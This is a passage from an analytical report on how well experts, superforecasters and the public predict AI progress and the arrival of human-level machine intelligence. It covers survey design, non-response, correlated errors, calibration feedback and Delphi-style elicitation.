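Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. Individual results on the organisers' scoring scale ran from about −6 to 2, with an average of −0.014 for people with short timelines and 0.059 for people with longer ones. Epoch AI calculated a p-value of 0.39, meaning a gap at least this large would appear in 39% of samples if the groups were equally accurate.

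The groups may still differ in accuracy, since five benchmarks over one year were not enough to distinguish them. Their timelines were also closer than their labels suggest. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group had dates between 2031 and 2040. People who expected HLMI after 2050 might have given much lower benchmark forecasts, but few of them took part.

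The survey could also help to test whether people with more experience in AI make more accurate forecasts, but neither published analysis makes that comparison. Binksmith and colleagues plotted the forecasts of groups with different amounts of AI experience, which shows who expected faster progress but not who was more accurate. Comparing each person's final score with their years in the field would show this, although the most experienced group would be small. Only about 15% of respondents, or roughly 60 people, had worked in AI for more than five years.

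Some people with a reputation in forecasting did well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting competitions, came 14th. This fits the evidence that good forecasters stay good, but it isn't a test, because these two were picked out after the results were known. A proper test would list people with strong track records in advance and report all their results.

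### How well respondents knew their own limits

The intervals offer another way to judge the forecasters. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, which is almost exactly what good calibration would produce. Only 58% did so for revenue. (The OSWorld figure may rest on the result that Epoch AI later corrected.)

This is better than most people manage with intervals, but there are two reasons for caution. First, only 111 to 149 people gave a valid interval for each question, well under half of those who answered it, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. Second, the average rests on only five results, because the more than 100 intervals for each question were all judged against the same result. If Cybench scores had stopped at 62%, nearly everyone's interval would have looked good, including those of people who had guessed.

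### Early results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions, so it could eventually provide a better comparison than the XPT. Some of its forecasts for 2026 already look too low.

GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro soon after the median expert had predicted 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

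Progress was faster than the median expert expected, but the percentages exaggerate the difference because the section was so small. A reader's comment below the institute's article points out that it had only 15 problems, and that the four best models at the time had each solved one. The median forecast of 14% therefore amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than their combined total.

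In April and May 2026, the panel made another checkable forecast, this time about AI models' "time horizons". METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon by how long its tasks would take a human expert. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Panelists forecast how long it would be by the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours.

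| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already close to the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. The result was also above the public's median. Unless METR revises the measurement, the final figure for 2026 cannot be lower than this. The survey stayed open until May 11, so a few panelists may have seen the result before they answered.

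The experts' two answers also imply different rates of progress. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027, but the experts' median answer was 2030. The median expert may have expected progress to slow, or the two medians may come from different people. Either way, a panelist asked for a date could give a later answer than one who is asked for next year's value and extends the trend.

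Superforecasters were slightly ahead of experts on both METR questions, whereas in 2022 they were behind experts on AI. The institute finds that the two groups now forecast similar progress on most topics, although experts still tend to expect more where the groups disagree. Forecasters also differ widely within each group. For example, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics.

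### Do forecasters always underestimate technology?

Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey expected some advances too late and others too early. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives median forecasts of about 2026 for a machine that writes a good essay for a high-school history class, and about 2050 for one that matches the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. ChatGPT was writing school essays by the end of 2022, and the Olympiad result of 2025 makes 2050 look much too late for the Putnam. Respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but robots were still far slower. These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because they predate modern language models.

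A much larger collection of forecasts points towards overestimation. Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues analysed 1,014,122 forecasts for a PNAS paper published in October 2026, an earlier version of which was called *The knowability of the future*. The forecasts came from the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi, as well as from Manifold and Metaculus. They covered ten years and 12 subject areas, with deadlines from hours to years away. The researchers describe the forecasts as highly calibrated overall in their abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

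Technology was one of the exceptions. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms gave probabilities that were too high for events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for events connected with elections. The overall result also depends heavily on sport and economics, which Gilead told the newspaper Globes made up 80% of the questions (*החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*).

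This finding and the XPT's can both be true, even though XPT forecasters gave AI results probabilities that were too low, because "technology" covers far more than AI benchmarks. The same forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. The type of question may also matter. A bet that a company will release a product by December can fail because of a delay or a legal dispute, even if the underlying technology improves as fast as expected. A benchmark score is reached if any company's model achieves it by the deadline.

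A forecaster should therefore not raise every AI probability because experts underestimated progress on MATH, or lower every one because markets overestimate technology, since each correction comes from a particular kind of question. The PNAS result also concerns the combined forecasts of whole platforms, so it doesn't show whether the AI experts or the skilled generalists on them were more accurate.

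### From benchmark scores to dates for HLMI

People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about HLMI. Epoch AI gives the example of two researchers, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031. Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. An important reason for the gap is that they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI, rather than about how fast the scores will rise.

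Suppose two forecasters disagreed about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, but both had forecast 40% on FrontierMath and 1.1 on RE-Bench for the end of 2025. Both would have received excellent scores, and nobody would have learned whose HLMI date was better. Even a long record of accurate benchmark forecasts could not settle their disagreement.

METR designed RE-Bench to measure the automation of AI research, but its tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, and few of them involve doing several things at once. Real research can involve millions of lines of code and goals that change along the way. Forecasters can therefore accept the same high RE-Bench score and still disagree about whether HLMI is close, depending on how soon they expect models to handle such work.

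Forecasts of AI's practical effects would better distinguish these views. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, has written that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The 2025 revenue figures are evidence against the second half of his remark, since even respondents who mostly expected HLMI within 15 years guessed too low. But revenue is an indirect measure of usefulness, because customers may pay for tools they are only trying out. Questions about how many hours of paid work AI systems complete without human help would be closer to the definition of HLMI, and forecasters who expect HLMI early should give quite different answers from those who expect it late.

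## How much does a timeline depend on who is on the panel?

People who follow AI closely have put human-level AI at around 2030, while a panel of prominent specialists put it in the 2050s. Their different definitions account for part of the gap. When groups answered the same question, members of different professions mostly agreed, but researchers educated on different continents gave dates decades apart.

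### Seven panels side by side

| Panel | Size | How people joined | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | 1,580 | Invited as authors at six AI venues | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 339 at launch | Invited as prominent specialists in four fields | A system on sale that beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |
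| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 60 at launch | Invited for their track record | Same as LEAP experts | 2047 if before 2100 |
| LEAP public, April–May 2026 | 1,400 at launch | Mostly volunteers from the institute's earlier studies | Same as LEAP experts | Not in the institute's summary |
| AI Digest respondents, winter 2024–25 | 421 | Volunteered, mainly through X and a newsletter | AI that is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
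| Metaculus users, 2025 | Open to anyone | Chose the question themselves | A system that meets four conditions, one involving robotics | 2031 |
| AI company leaders, 2024–25 | 4 | Spoke or wrote in public | Each used different words | No median; dates from 2026 to 2035 |

Portfolio reports the AI Impacts date, and Grace and colleagues quote the Metaculus one, which had been 2039 two years earlier.

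The Forecasting Research Institute took the company leaders' forecasts from their public remarks, not from a survey. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI thought AI might exceed the intelligence of all humans by 2027 or 2028. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years, or until 2030 to 2035. The institute summarises the leaders' range as 2026 to 2029, which excludes Hassabis's forecast. All four run companies that need investors and staff, so they have a reason to sound confident in public.

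### Different people or different definitions?

The AI Digest and AI Impacts surveys both ran in December 2024, so their respondents had seen much the same news, but their medians are 12 years apart. The AI Digest's definition was easier to meet because, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it covered only cognitive tasks, not physical work. The AI Digest's respondents had also volunteered because they were interested in AI forecasts. Neither group answered the other's question, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definition.

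The dates in the table suggest that people who choose to forecast AI give earlier dates than people whom researchers recruit. Metaculus users gave 2031 and LEAP experts gave 2050, even though Metaculus requires some robotics and LEAP requires none. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, but definitions alone do not easily explain the order of the dates.

The definition used in the question affects a timeline much more than the choice between experts and superforecasters. When LEAP put the same question to both groups, their medians were three years apart. AI Impacts put differently worded questions to random groups of the same researchers, and the medians were 56 years apart. Some disagreement has nothing to do with definitions, however. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different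 conclusions.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the company leaders with its own panel, using a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. It first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after readers criticized it. The question had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the scenario best matched reality, and the average answer was 23%. That share is not a probability, since an expert certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the scenario would give it no chance of winning a majority. The panel's median of 2050 is better evidence that its experts expect slower progress than the company leaders do.

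### How LEAP chose its members

Most earlier surveys drew on authors at AI conferences. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. It looked for computer scientists among the most cited authors and the writers of top-rated conference papers. The economists came from lists of cited authors, an existing panel of US economists and conferences on the economics of AI. The institute approached contributors to leading models and employees of well-funded AI companies for industry, and research staff at think tanks and similar organisations for policy. It also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI and 172 people recommended by other invitees.

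| Group | People on the institute's lists | Took part | Share | Members after regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy researchers | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The last column sorts people by their current job, not by the list where the institute found them. Its total is higher, probably because it includes people others recommended. Policy researchers make up 35% of the panel, but the institute gives the four professions equal weight in its published results.

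Taking part in LEAP is more work than answering a one-off survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy. Even so, 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first, though only 4% fewer completed the third than the second.

### Do professions disagree?

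The institute compared every pair of professions on each forecast that clearly concerned the speed of AI progress, to test the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and employees of AI companies are enthusiastic. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the professions may differ slightly. But the comparisons are not independent, because one unusual group affects three pairs at once and its members may answer many questions in a similar way.

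These tests could have missed moderate differences. With about 70 people in each profession, they would reliably detect only gaps of around half a standard deviation or more. Small samples also affect the comparison between experts and other groups. Experts were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on 69% of forecasts, but from the public on only 9%. There were 1,400 people in the public sample and only 60 superforecasters, so a gap that was significant for the public could have gone undetected for superforecasters.

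Across the whole panel, individual experts differ far more than the professions do. A quarter of the experts said generative AI would assist 9% or less of US working hours in 2030, and another quarter said 30% or more. The median expert said 18% and the median member of the public said 10%, a much smaller gap than the spread among the experts.

The institute also separated disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. It treated the panel's forecasts as one large distribution and split its variance into two parts:

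total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the variance and uncertainty within individual forecasts for 49%. On the question about working hours, disagreement accounted for 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 47% in those for 2030, so the choice of forecasters mattered more for the later date.

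Studies in other fields have found larger gaps between professions. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies* (Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies of expert opinion on energy costs. In one of these, Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013) combined three surveys on nuclear power and found that industry experts expected costs in 2030 to be about a third higher than academics did, with public-sector experts in between. They later combined 16 surveys of 169 experts on five energy technologies and found that the effect of an expert's employer varied by technology.

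The nuclear result shows that people are not always optimistic about their own industry. It also means LEAP's finding may not hold for every question about AI. For example, industry staff could agree with economists about benchmark scores but disagree with them about costs.

### Region, seniority and interest in AGI

The largest tested difference between groups of AI researchers is regional. In 2016, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a degree from North America. The gap was similar between the two largest countries, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

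*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also reports a regression that adjusts for gender, citations, seniority and the framing of the question. Compared with respondents educated in Asia, those educated in North America still expected a wait nearly three times as long, and those educated in Europe expected one about 1.7 times as long. Many of the respondents educated in Asia were working elsewhere by the time of the survey, so where they worked does not fully explain their views.

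Seniority and citations had no significant effect. The regression linked fewer citations to slightly later dates, but this could easily be due to chance. It therefore does not support the statement in LEAP's white paper that the 2016 survey linked fewer citations to earlier dates.

Grace and colleagues also found a significant regional gap in 2022 and 2023. The evidence from 2019 is weaker. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from that year of authors from the same two conferences as in 2016. Respondents educated in Asia expected a wait 49% shorter than those educated in North America. But when the model included features of the survey, region was no longer significant, and the only significant factor was how the question was framed.

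Interest in AGI also seems to go with earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asking when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 among people at two AGI conferences in Oxford, 2048 among a group from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both the most cited AI authors and members of a Greek AI association.

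Seventy-two of the 170 respondents came from the AGI conferences, and the median for all respondents was also 2040. If each group had carried equal weight, the overall median would have been later. The AGI group was large partly because 65% of those invited replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors. The AGI group's earlier date could reflect better knowledge of the subject, or it could reflect the beliefs that drew them to it, since people who attend a conference on AGI have usually decided that AGI is worth working on.

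### Experts and non-experts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, often 15 to 25 years ahead. However, people who publish predictions are an unusual sample, because someone who does not expect human-level AI for a century has less reason to write about it, whether or not they are an expert.

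AI Impacts later split the experts in the same collection into smaller groups and found that AGI researchers tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. Combining all experts had hidden this difference.

Whether the public expects faster or slower AI progress than experts can depend on how researchers put the sample together. LEAP weighted its public sample to match the US population, and its members expected slower progress than experts on 71% of forecasts. Toby Walsh found the opposite in 2017, when he surveyed non-experts with an interest in AI. They gave dates decades earlier than his AI and robotics experts did.

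LEAP's researchers considered whether the public forecast slower progress because of carelessness or poor understanding. They used results from earlier studies to compare accurate members of the public with inaccurate ones. Neither group consistently expected faster progress than the other, so the less careful respondents probably did not cause the public's slower forecasts.

### People who do not answer

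Survey organisers can look up some facts about everyone they invite and compare the people who reply with those who don't, but they cannot measure the opinions of those who don't reply.

| Survey | How respondents differed from others invited |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Fewer citations on average (2,740 against 4,528) and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1) |
| 2019 | Lower h-indexes, a measure of output and citations, and more likely to work in academia |
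| 2023 | Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at 84% |
| LEAP | More had ties to effective altruism (28% against 14%), and fewer worked at top AI laboratories (8% against 18%) |

A difference in response rates between groups changes the result only if the groups also hold different views. The 2016 differences in citations and seniority probably had little effect on the result, since neither predicted the dates people gave.

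The lower response from people educated in Asia matters more, because they expect HLMI sooner. Suppose they made up 30% of respondents in 2023. If they had responded at the overall rate, they would have made up about 36%. Multiplying those six percentage points by the 44-year regional gap from 2016 gives a correction of two to three years. This is only a rough upper estimate, since medians can't be averaged this way and the gap with Europe was smaller. AI Impacts agrees that an unbiased survey would give an earlier date.

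Critics have also worried that people who think a lot about advanced AI are more likely to reply. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Even if all of them had given dates earlier than the median, removing them would move the median only to about the 54th percentile of the original answers.

AI Impacts also estimates that about 15% of people who look at the survey leave without answering anything. They can see only the first three pages before they have to answer, so most of them do not know what the rest of the survey contains.

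LEAP's organisers adjusted for non-response by raking, a method pollsters often use. They gave each respondent a weight, then changed the weights repeatedly until the panel matched the invited group in age, gender, continent, experience and several other characteristics. The share with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, fell from 28% to 12%, and the share from top laboratories rose from 8% to 16%, but the main results hardly changed.

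Raking assumes that people who replied have similar views to people with the same characteristics who did not. If the busiest laboratory staff declined and had the shortest timelines, giving more weight to their less busy colleagues would not recover the missing views. Weighting also cannot recover the views of people who were never invited, such as the laboratory staff missing from the AI Impacts surveys.

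### A change of mind or a change of panel

A survey's median can move because people change their minds or because different people answer. Grace and colleagues checked whether the four venues they added in 2023 had caused that year's median HLMI date to move 13 years earlier. The 58% of respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample, so the added venues do not explain the shift.

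Turnover among the authors at those two conferences is also unlikely to explain the change. If a third of them were new in 2023 and everyone else kept the same date, the newcomers would need dates 39 years earlier than the others to bring the average forward by 13 years. That would put HLMI in 2021, two years before the survey. Many researchers must therefore have changed their minds.

The five-year drop between 2023 and 2024 is harder to interpret. If the regional gap were still 44 years, a rise of about 11 percentage points in the share of respondents educated in Asia could produce the drop without any change in opinion. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, which made it easier for the mix of respondents to change. Comparing the two samples by region would help show whether opinion had changed.

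The best way to detect a change of mind is to ask the same people again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and were able to match 49 usable ones to the same person's earlier answers. Within this matched group, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

The change was not statistically significant, and part of it may not reflect a new opinion. The survey asked about waiting times, so someone who answered 46 years in both 2016 and 2019 would seem to have moved their forecast from 2062 to 2065.

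Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 289 people who had not taken part in 2016, and their median was 2060. The 2016 median, recalculated with the same method, was 2058. Although these medians differ by only two years, the people who answered both surveys gave dates 14 years later the second time. The new participants also had an easier definition, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. With the original definition, their median might have been later than 2060.

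The 49 people who replied in 2019 were not typical of the 2016 sample. Only 14% had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. This may be why their 2016 forecast was later than the full sample's. It cannot explain why their forecast had changed by 2019, because the same 49 people gave both answers.

LEAP has a larger group of repeat respondents, but they have not yet answered the AGI question twice. The 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and eighth surveys predicted how important AI would be by 2040. They used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

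Over about nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, these changes reflect revised opinions, at least among those who stayed on the panel. Some participants changed their answers by much more than the averages changed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

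### Why diversity can matter more than size

Averaging forecasts reduces errors that differ from person to person. If one panelist's date is ten years too early and another's is ten years too late, their average is right. But if both are ten years too late because they relied on the same mistaken argument, the average is also ten years too late.

Suppose each panelist has a typical error of s years, and the errors of any two panelists have a correlation of r. The error variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n²:

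[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The second part shrinks as the panel grows, but the first part, rs², does not. The table shows the typical error of the average when each person's typical error is 10 years.

| Panel size | Error when r = 0.5 | Error when r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 100 | 7.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 7.1 years | 3.2 years |

The average forecast of ten people whose errors are mostly unrelated has a smaller error than that of 1,000 people who tend to make the same mistakes. This would be true even if each of the ten were somewhat less accurate, as long as their typical individual error was below about 16 years.

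Shared errors also don't show up in the survey data. The variance between panelists' answers is, on average, s²(1 − r), which leaves out the error they have in common. With 1,000 people and r = 0.5, the answers would have a standard deviation of about 7.1 years. The usual formula would then give the average a standard error of 0.2 years, although its real typical error is 7.1 years. A narrow confidence interval around a survey's date is therefore weak evidence that the date is close to the truth.

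Nobody knows r for HLMI dates, because HLMI has not arrived. But r is probably high, since AI researchers share many of their sources, and experts and superforecasters both made the same mistake about the Olympiad gold medal in the 2022 tournament.

Recruiting from several professions may not lower r by much. LEAP's four professions gave similar forecasts, perhaps because they reached the same conclusion separately or because they relied on the same sources. Recruiting from several regions may add more useful variety, given the large gap between regions in 2016, but people who disagree can still make related errors.

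Organisers can estimate r for short-term questions by checking whether the same panelists tend to be wrong in the same direction. LEAP could calculate this within and between its professions as its questions close. If economists' errors were only weakly related to those of computer scientists, adding 20 economists to a panel of computer scientists would help more than adding 200 more computer scientists.

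## Do feedback and discussion improve the forecasts?

People become better calibrated once they see a summary of their past errors, but the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of question. Discussion can make a group's estimate more accurate, but it can also bring members into agreement without improving accuracy. Two long projects used debate to try to settle disagreements about the dangers of AI, but few participants in either changed their minds because of it.

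Forecasters can receive four kinds of feedback:

| Kind | What the forecaster learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What happened | An AI system reached the Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 |
| Calibration | How often their forecasts at each level of confidence came true | Of the events they called 80% likely, 65% happened |
| New evidence or a briefing | More about the subject | A new benchmark record, or a paper on AI policy |
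| Other people's forecasts | What others expect, and why | The panel's median, with comments |

### Outcomes and calibration

Forecasters often remain overconfident even after they learn the outcomes. Economists who answer the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly survey can regularly compare their forecasts with official figures, yet Sandy Campbell and Don Moore found that they were 53% confident on average and right only 23% of the time. In a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal, people forecasting football games improved when they saw how closely their confidence matched their accuracy, but hardly improved when they learned only the results.

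People who forecast technology may not learn whether their forecasts came true. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looked at 40 breakthroughs that MIT's *Technology Review* had predicted 10 to 15 years earlier. Only four had reached sales of more than $10 billion, though that is a demanding standard. The poor record may be partly because the long wait kept the forecasters from getting any feedback.

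Feedback can improve people's calibration quickly. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had much the same result.

One session of 200 judgements could be enough to show a forecaster that she is overconfident. If she spread them evenly over six levels of confidence, from 50% to 100%, she would make about 33 at each level. Suppose she is right only 65% of the time when she says 80%. If she were well calibrated, the share she got right in 30 such forecasts would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. Her 15-point shortfall is about twice that, so it is unlikely to be bad luck.

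The improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A forecaster who has practised on general-knowledge questions may therefore still be overconfident about AI. Practice at forecasting next year's AI benchmark scores would be closer to the subject, but no one has shown that it improves forecasts of events decades away.

Commercial courses offer a shorter version of this training. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a webinar where two people new to the idea were grossly overconfident at first and perfectly calibrated on the final set of questions. Two people are weak evidence, and a short test can make someone look better calibrated than they are. Someone whose "90%" answers are right only 70% of the time still has a 12% chance of getting exactly nine out of ten right.

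Forecasters also can't learn more about the events themselves from calibration feedback. Cleo, the hypothetical forecaster who gave every event either 0% or 100%, could learn from it to say 20% and 80% instead, which would improve her Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16, the same as Ben's. To do better than Ben, she would have to learn something new about the events.

### Briefings and wider intervals

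Experts on a technology may know little about the laws, prices and public attitudes that also affect its future. In a pilot study reported in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) briefed some forecasters on policy, economic and social factors and gave no help to others. The briefed forecasters gave wider intervals than the rest. As a further step, the researchers propose that technical experts and specialists in policy and technology adoption take turns contributing to a forecast.

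Experts' intervals are often too narrow, so there is good reason to want wider ones. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* reports on a survey about the size of the COVID-19 pandemic. Experts gave ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the result, but on average fewer than half of the results fell inside them. Non-experts were even more overconfident.

But anyone can avoid misses by giving a range too wide to be useful. The interval score, a standard way to grade ranges, therefore penalises both width and misses. For an 80% interval, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The table compares two hypothetical 80% intervals for the arrival of HLMI.

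| HLMI arrives in | Score for 2035–2045 | Score for 2030–2065 |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 10 | 35 |
| 2050 | 60 | 35 |
| 2070 | 260 | 85 |

The wider range is better only if the narrower one misses by more than two and a half years. A briefing that widened everyone's intervals would therefore improve the forecasts of overconfident experts but worsen those of experts who were already well calibrated. Researchers would have to score forecasts from briefed and unbriefed experts against real outcomes to learn which effect was larger.

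A wider range can still be centred on the wrong value. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of energy costs against the values observed in 2019. Those values fell within the statistical models' ranges more often than within the experts' ranges, but all the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Widening the experts' ranges equally in both directions would have included more of the observed values, but the median would have stayed just as pessimistic.

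How much a policy briefing would help people forecast AI timelines depends on the question. Laws on the use of AI should hardly affect the date of HLMI, which depends only on what machines can do. They matter more for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which requires the system to be on sale. A briefing that listed only obstacles could also move everyone's median later, so organisers would need to include reasons why progress might speed up.

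### New evidence in the middle of a survey

The AI Digest survey shows how forecasts responded to one piece of news, OpenAI's announcement of o3. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. Binksmith and colleagues point out that o3 had beaten the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 before 2025 began.

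The final result was 40.7%, so these errors imply that the median respondent first expected the record to rise from 2% to about 11% in a year, a gain of 9 points. After o3 was announced, the median respondent expected a rise from 24% to about 51%, a gain of 27 points, but the actual gain was about 17. Respondents had updated their starting point and also expected faster progress, but they overestimated the pace. If they had added the original 9 points to the new record, they would have forecast 33%, about 8 points too low and roughly as accurate as the forecast they made.

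Different people answered before and after the announcement, so this was not an experiment. Those who waited until January may have differed in other ways from those who answered in the first week.

The same news may have misled people about SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score because o3 was given five attempts per problem and their question allowed only one. According to Epoch AI, some respondents took 72% as their starting point and expected rapid progress from there. Others still used the old record of 55%, probably because the organisers did not update the survey's reference figures until several weeks after it opened. The overall median forecast for this benchmark was about 7 points too high.

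### Delphi and IDEA

Organisers who want experts to learn from each other have to prevent the loudest or most senior person from deciding the result. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, does this by keeping the answers anonymous:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone.
2. A facilitator summarises the answers, often with the reasons given, and sends the summary to everyone.
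3. Each expert answers again, with the option of changing their first answer.
4. The facilitator repeats the process until the experts agree or their answers stop changing, then combines the final answers with equal weights.

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", includes a meeting. The chapter on expert judgement by Baret, Révai and colleagues for an OECD project on AI and skills describes the steps:

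1. Each expert privately answers the questions of interest, along with seed questions whose answers the organisers can check.
2. A facilitator leads a discussion, usually online, to share evidence and make sure everyone understands the questions in the same way.
3. Each expert privately answers the questions of interest again.
4. The organisers combine these second answers, giving more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions.

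Discussion in IDEA is mainly meant to clear up misunderstandings. Experts do not have to agree, and anyone who disagrees with the group can say so in the second private round. Delphi usually continues until the experts reach consensus, so some may give in because they are tired of answering.

The OECD project used a modified Delphi method to ask computer scientists whether AI could solve questions from tests that people take, such as the OECD's survey of adults' reading and number skills. A core group of 10 to 15 experts filled in a survey, saw the results and discussed them online for three hours. The organisers then invited them to revise their ratings, but nobody did. The experts had often explained in the meeting how they would change their answers, and may have seen no need to repeat a long survey.

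The meetings still showed why the ratings differed. On the number questions, some experts had rated a system built only for those questions, while others had imagined a system with general mathematical ability. The discussion showed that they held similar views of what AI could do. Forecasts of AI timelines could differ for the same reason, since respondents may have different events in mind when they forecast HLMI. Having respondents meet between two rounds of forecasts could show how much of the spread comes from this.

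Delphi's record on accuracy is mixed. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts about health technology, cites research in which repeated rounds improved accuracy. But a Delphi panel can agree on something false if its members share a bias. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, British and Japanese experts used Delphi to forecast the automation of housework. British men were notably optimistic and Japanese men notably pessimistic, so a panel from only one of the countries would have given a different forecast.

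### When seeing other people's answers helps

Two well-known experiments on social influence seem to contradict each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked groups of 12 students factual questions about geography and crime in Switzerland. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, some groups saw nothing, some saw the group's average and some saw every member's estimate. In the groups that saw this information, estimates became less diverse but no more accurate on the whole, and members became more confident.

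In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker and colleagues put people in groups of 40 and let them revise their estimates twice. In decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. The group's average became more accurate, even though its members' answers also became more similar. In centralised groups, one person was connected to everybody else, and the group moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

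A simple model explains these results. Each person mixes their own estimate with the average of the estimates they see:

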